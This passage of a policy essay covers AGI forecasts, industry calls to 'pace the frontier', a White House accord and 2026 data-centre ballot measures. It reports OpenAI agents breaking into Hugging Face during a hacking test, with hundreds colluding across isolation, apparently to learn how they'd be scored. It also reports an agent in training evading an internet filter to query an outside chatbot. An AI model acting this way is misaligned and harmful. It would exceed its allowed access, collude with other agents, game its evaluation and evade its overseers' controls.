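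The same disappointment could also support stricter regulation. In Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5 Rollout Disaster Ruined My Faith in AGI* (2025), the consultant Said Kaymakci wrote that he had always worried about overregulation but now wanted independent audits and a federal board able to recall dangerous systems. He argued that companies had misled investors if AGI was far off, and that if it was close, a company that couldn't manage a product launch shouldn't be trusted with it.

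### Did safety advocates cry wolf?

Gary Marcus, who favours regulation but doubts that AGI is near, argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that talk of imminent AGI made governments want the technology and use unreliable systems in war. He also fears that people will ignore the warnings when real AGI arrives. Whether advocates have cried wolf depends on which of their predicted dates had passed.

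| Prediction | Made by | Standing in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI will write 90% of code within three to six months | Amodei, March 2025 | Wrong for the economy as a whole |
| Very powerful AI will be buildable by the end of 2026, with many copies running in 2027 | Jack Clark, August 2025 | Due within weeks, and looks too early |
| A superhuman coder will arrive in March 2027 | *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Not yet due |
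| AGI by 2027 is plausible | Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Not yet due |

Amodei's forecast is the one that clearly failed. In September 2025 Zvi estimated that AI was writing about 40% of all code and 20% to 25% of production code. A commenter replied that Amodei had never made clear whether he meant code at Anthropic or everywhere. If he meant Anthropic, he was only a few months early, since the company said in January 2026 that AI wrote 70% to 90% of its code. But a forecast that vague is a poor basis for policy, and policymakers could fairly hold the vagueness against him.

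Clark's forecast used Amodei's own definition of powerful AI, which is very demanding. METR found in November that the best models were weak at judgement, so the forecast will probably fail too. Both men help run an AI company, so their misses are as much evidence about sales talk as about safety campaigners, though Anthropic's leaders both sell AI and campaign for safety.

The best-known "failure" was partly the newspapers' fault, because they mistook 2027 for the median forecast behind *AI 2027*. But the year is in the title, so the misreading was foreseeable.

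No survey seems to have measured whether these episodes cost safety advocates their credibility. The closest evidence is about officials' beliefs on AI. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, questioned 111 national security practitioners and policymakers (Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*). Their median best guess for AGI was 2032, and a third expected humans to permanently lose control of AI within ten years, according to IST's *AI and the Future of National Security*. Forty per cent saw at least a 5% chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills at least ten million people.

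These people had not concluded that AGI was a fantasy. They believed in the risk but did not expect action, and IST didn't ask whom they trusted. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* predicts that safety will continue to rank below rapid development.

*What Washington Says About AGI* used a scoring prompt to rate what members of Congress say about AI. It counted roughly 20 of the 535 members as "AGI-pilled", or convinced that AGI is a serious prospect. Most of the others who talk about AI focus on China. There is no earlier count to show whether the number of AGI-pilled members has risen or fallen.

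### From transparency to "pacing"

In early 2026 the White House still saw worry about AI as the danger. In January David Sacks warned that America could lose the AI race because of pessimism, according to Fortune's *David Sacks warns America could lose the AI race because of pessimism* (2026).

Amodei came to support stricter regulation in stages. In June he wrote that advocates, including Anthropic, had mostly asked for modest measures such as transparency laws because nothing more had seemed possible. He now thought the evidence of AI's power and risks was "undeniable", and gave Claude Mythos Preview's threat to cybersecurity as the main example. He wanted Trump's executive order on AI to go further and require tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, and for AI that automates AI research (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). David Sacks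 accused him of wanting a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that license American drivers. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that many industries thrive under safety regulation.

In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR's August investigation found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test would score them. The same month, employees of AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*.

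OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September an agent in a training run got past an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot. The company stopped that run and paused other training and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

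By then the heads of the leading companies were openly asking for a slower pace. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that he had changed his mind partly because AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly by helping to build its successors. His other reason was that the Hugging Face attack had shown agents pursuing targets nobody had given them. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

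He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety claims. Anthropic promised to do this whatever others did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones and find ways to verify it.

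Amodei had thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, so he thought an extra year or two would now be useful. Altman and Musk backed him, and Altman promised to match the first step.

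### Washington's answer

Trump refused to slow down, saying "Whoever wins AI wins," as Alberto reports. China's leader, Xi Jinping, was no more receptive and called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". But on 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and the Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police" (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026).

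The Accord was a real change for a White House whose officials had called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction a year earlier, but it didn't require anyone to slow down.

In November, in Part 2 of his essay, Amodei asked for legislation based on five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. He still rejected a pause as "infeasible and undesirable". He also opposed any federal law that would stop states from going further or shield companies from lawsuits.

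Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed about state laws and lawsuits but doubted that the other measures would have much force. A company could write a risk report that met the letter of the law while hiding what mattered. He thought Anthropic had already shown how, by writing one safety framework for a California law and keeping another as its real policy. Companies had also given evaluators less access than promised, to protect trade secrets.

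### Who gains from a slower race?

Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and about to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that a company in the lead shouldn't decide how fast AI develops, even if its chief executive's concern was genuine. Others called Amodei's essay a marketing ploy.

The essay itself gives some support to this suspicion. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If every company slows down equally, the leader stays in the lead. Rules that require expensive audits can also burden small competitors more than large ones.

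But a slowdown would also cost Anthropic a lot. According to Hindustan Times, Aschenbrenner, who has a large stake in the company, thinks heavy restrictions would cut its annualised revenue at the end of 2027 by about two-thirds. That would still be about five times its October rate, so Anthropic could sincerely support a slowdown and still grow. A firm that only wanted protection from rivals would also have little reason to invite state laws and lawsuits. The best evidence of danger doesn't depend on Amodei's motives either, since the worst incident happened at a competitor and METR investigated it.

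Karpf's objection applies most strongly to the voluntary parts of the plan. Amodei mostly conceded the point in November, when he wrote that nobody should trust large technology companies' self-regulation "as a complete solution" (quoted by Zvi). Limits set by a public regulator would answer the objection better than any chief executive's promise.

### Data centres on the ballot

On 3 November voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and chose new limits in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Harwood, North Dakota, was the exception. Ohio had 21 of the measures, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. Many of the measures stopped well short of a ban. Some lasted only 180 days, and a common type capped a site's electricity demand at 25 megawatts. Others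 were stricter, such as a ten-year ban in Kansas on sites using more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, reported in The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026).

Opposition to data centres reached the larger contests too. Democrats who had campaigned partly on a moratorium won the governorships of Texas and Georgia. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat after calling his Republican opponent "the face of data centers", according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). Trump had said that communities refusing data centres would become "backwards and poor". The industry's spending did not prevent these defeats. One group opposed to data centres estimated that companies and their allies had outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026).

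These polls give an idea of what voters were objecting to:

| Poll, 2026 | Finding |
| --- | --- |
| AI Policy Institute, June | 86% of likely voters want a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI |
| Heatmap, August | 75% oppose data centres in their community |
| Ohio Northern University, October | 55% of Ohio adults oppose them in their community |
| NBC exit poll, November | 56% call AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress |

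The NBC question combined AI with data centres, so it can't show which mattered. A Marquette poll in Wisconsin found strong opposition to data centres but ranked them below the cost of living, immigration and the economy among voters' concerns. A Florida organiser told Mother Jones that people on the doorstep kept bringing up utility bills and data centres. Energy was already expensive because of the war in Iran, which Martin thinks also drove the Democratic victories.

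### AGI, incidents or electricity bills?

Different groups had different reasons for alarm in 2026. Local concerns explain voters' alarm better than any forecast about AGI does. National Law Review lists the issues behind the ballot measures as power demand, the size of the sites, a say in decisions, tax incentives and the speed of approvals, none of which depends on when AGI arrives.

Incidents seem to have mattered most in Congress, as the headline of IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* suggests. The article also reports that Representative Ted Lieu renewed his call for a legally required "kill switch" after an Anthropic researcher resigned that September. The researcher had warned that AI could kill everyone, so Lieu was responding partly to a prediction.

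The break-in added to a concern company leaders already had. Amodei called for mandatory testing in June, a month before the break-in, and in September he put AI's role in building AI first among his reasons. But he based his June argument on what Mythos Preview could already do to computer systems, not on a date for AGI.

The public was already worried before the break-in. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to deregulation on 10 and 11 June. The institute campaigns on AI policy, and an off switch is easy to support when nobody mentions its drawbacks. More importantly, nobody seems to have published results from repeating the same questions after July, so the effect of the break-in on public opinion is unknown.

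Expectations of AGI were also high in early 2025, and Vice President Vance had read *AI 2027*, but the White House kept trying to remove rules. In 2026 high expectations coincided with real break-ins, and within three months there were training pauses and an accord. The comparison is rough, because the models were also much stronger by then and the effect of the incidents can't be isolated. Still, it suggests that forecasts alone didn't move the government much.

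If so, the urgency could fade after a quiet year even if the models keep improving. The anger over data centres may last longer, but it is a poor substitute, because a developer that paid for its own power plant could satisfy many of the voters who backed a 25-megawatt cap without making the models trained in its data centres any safer.
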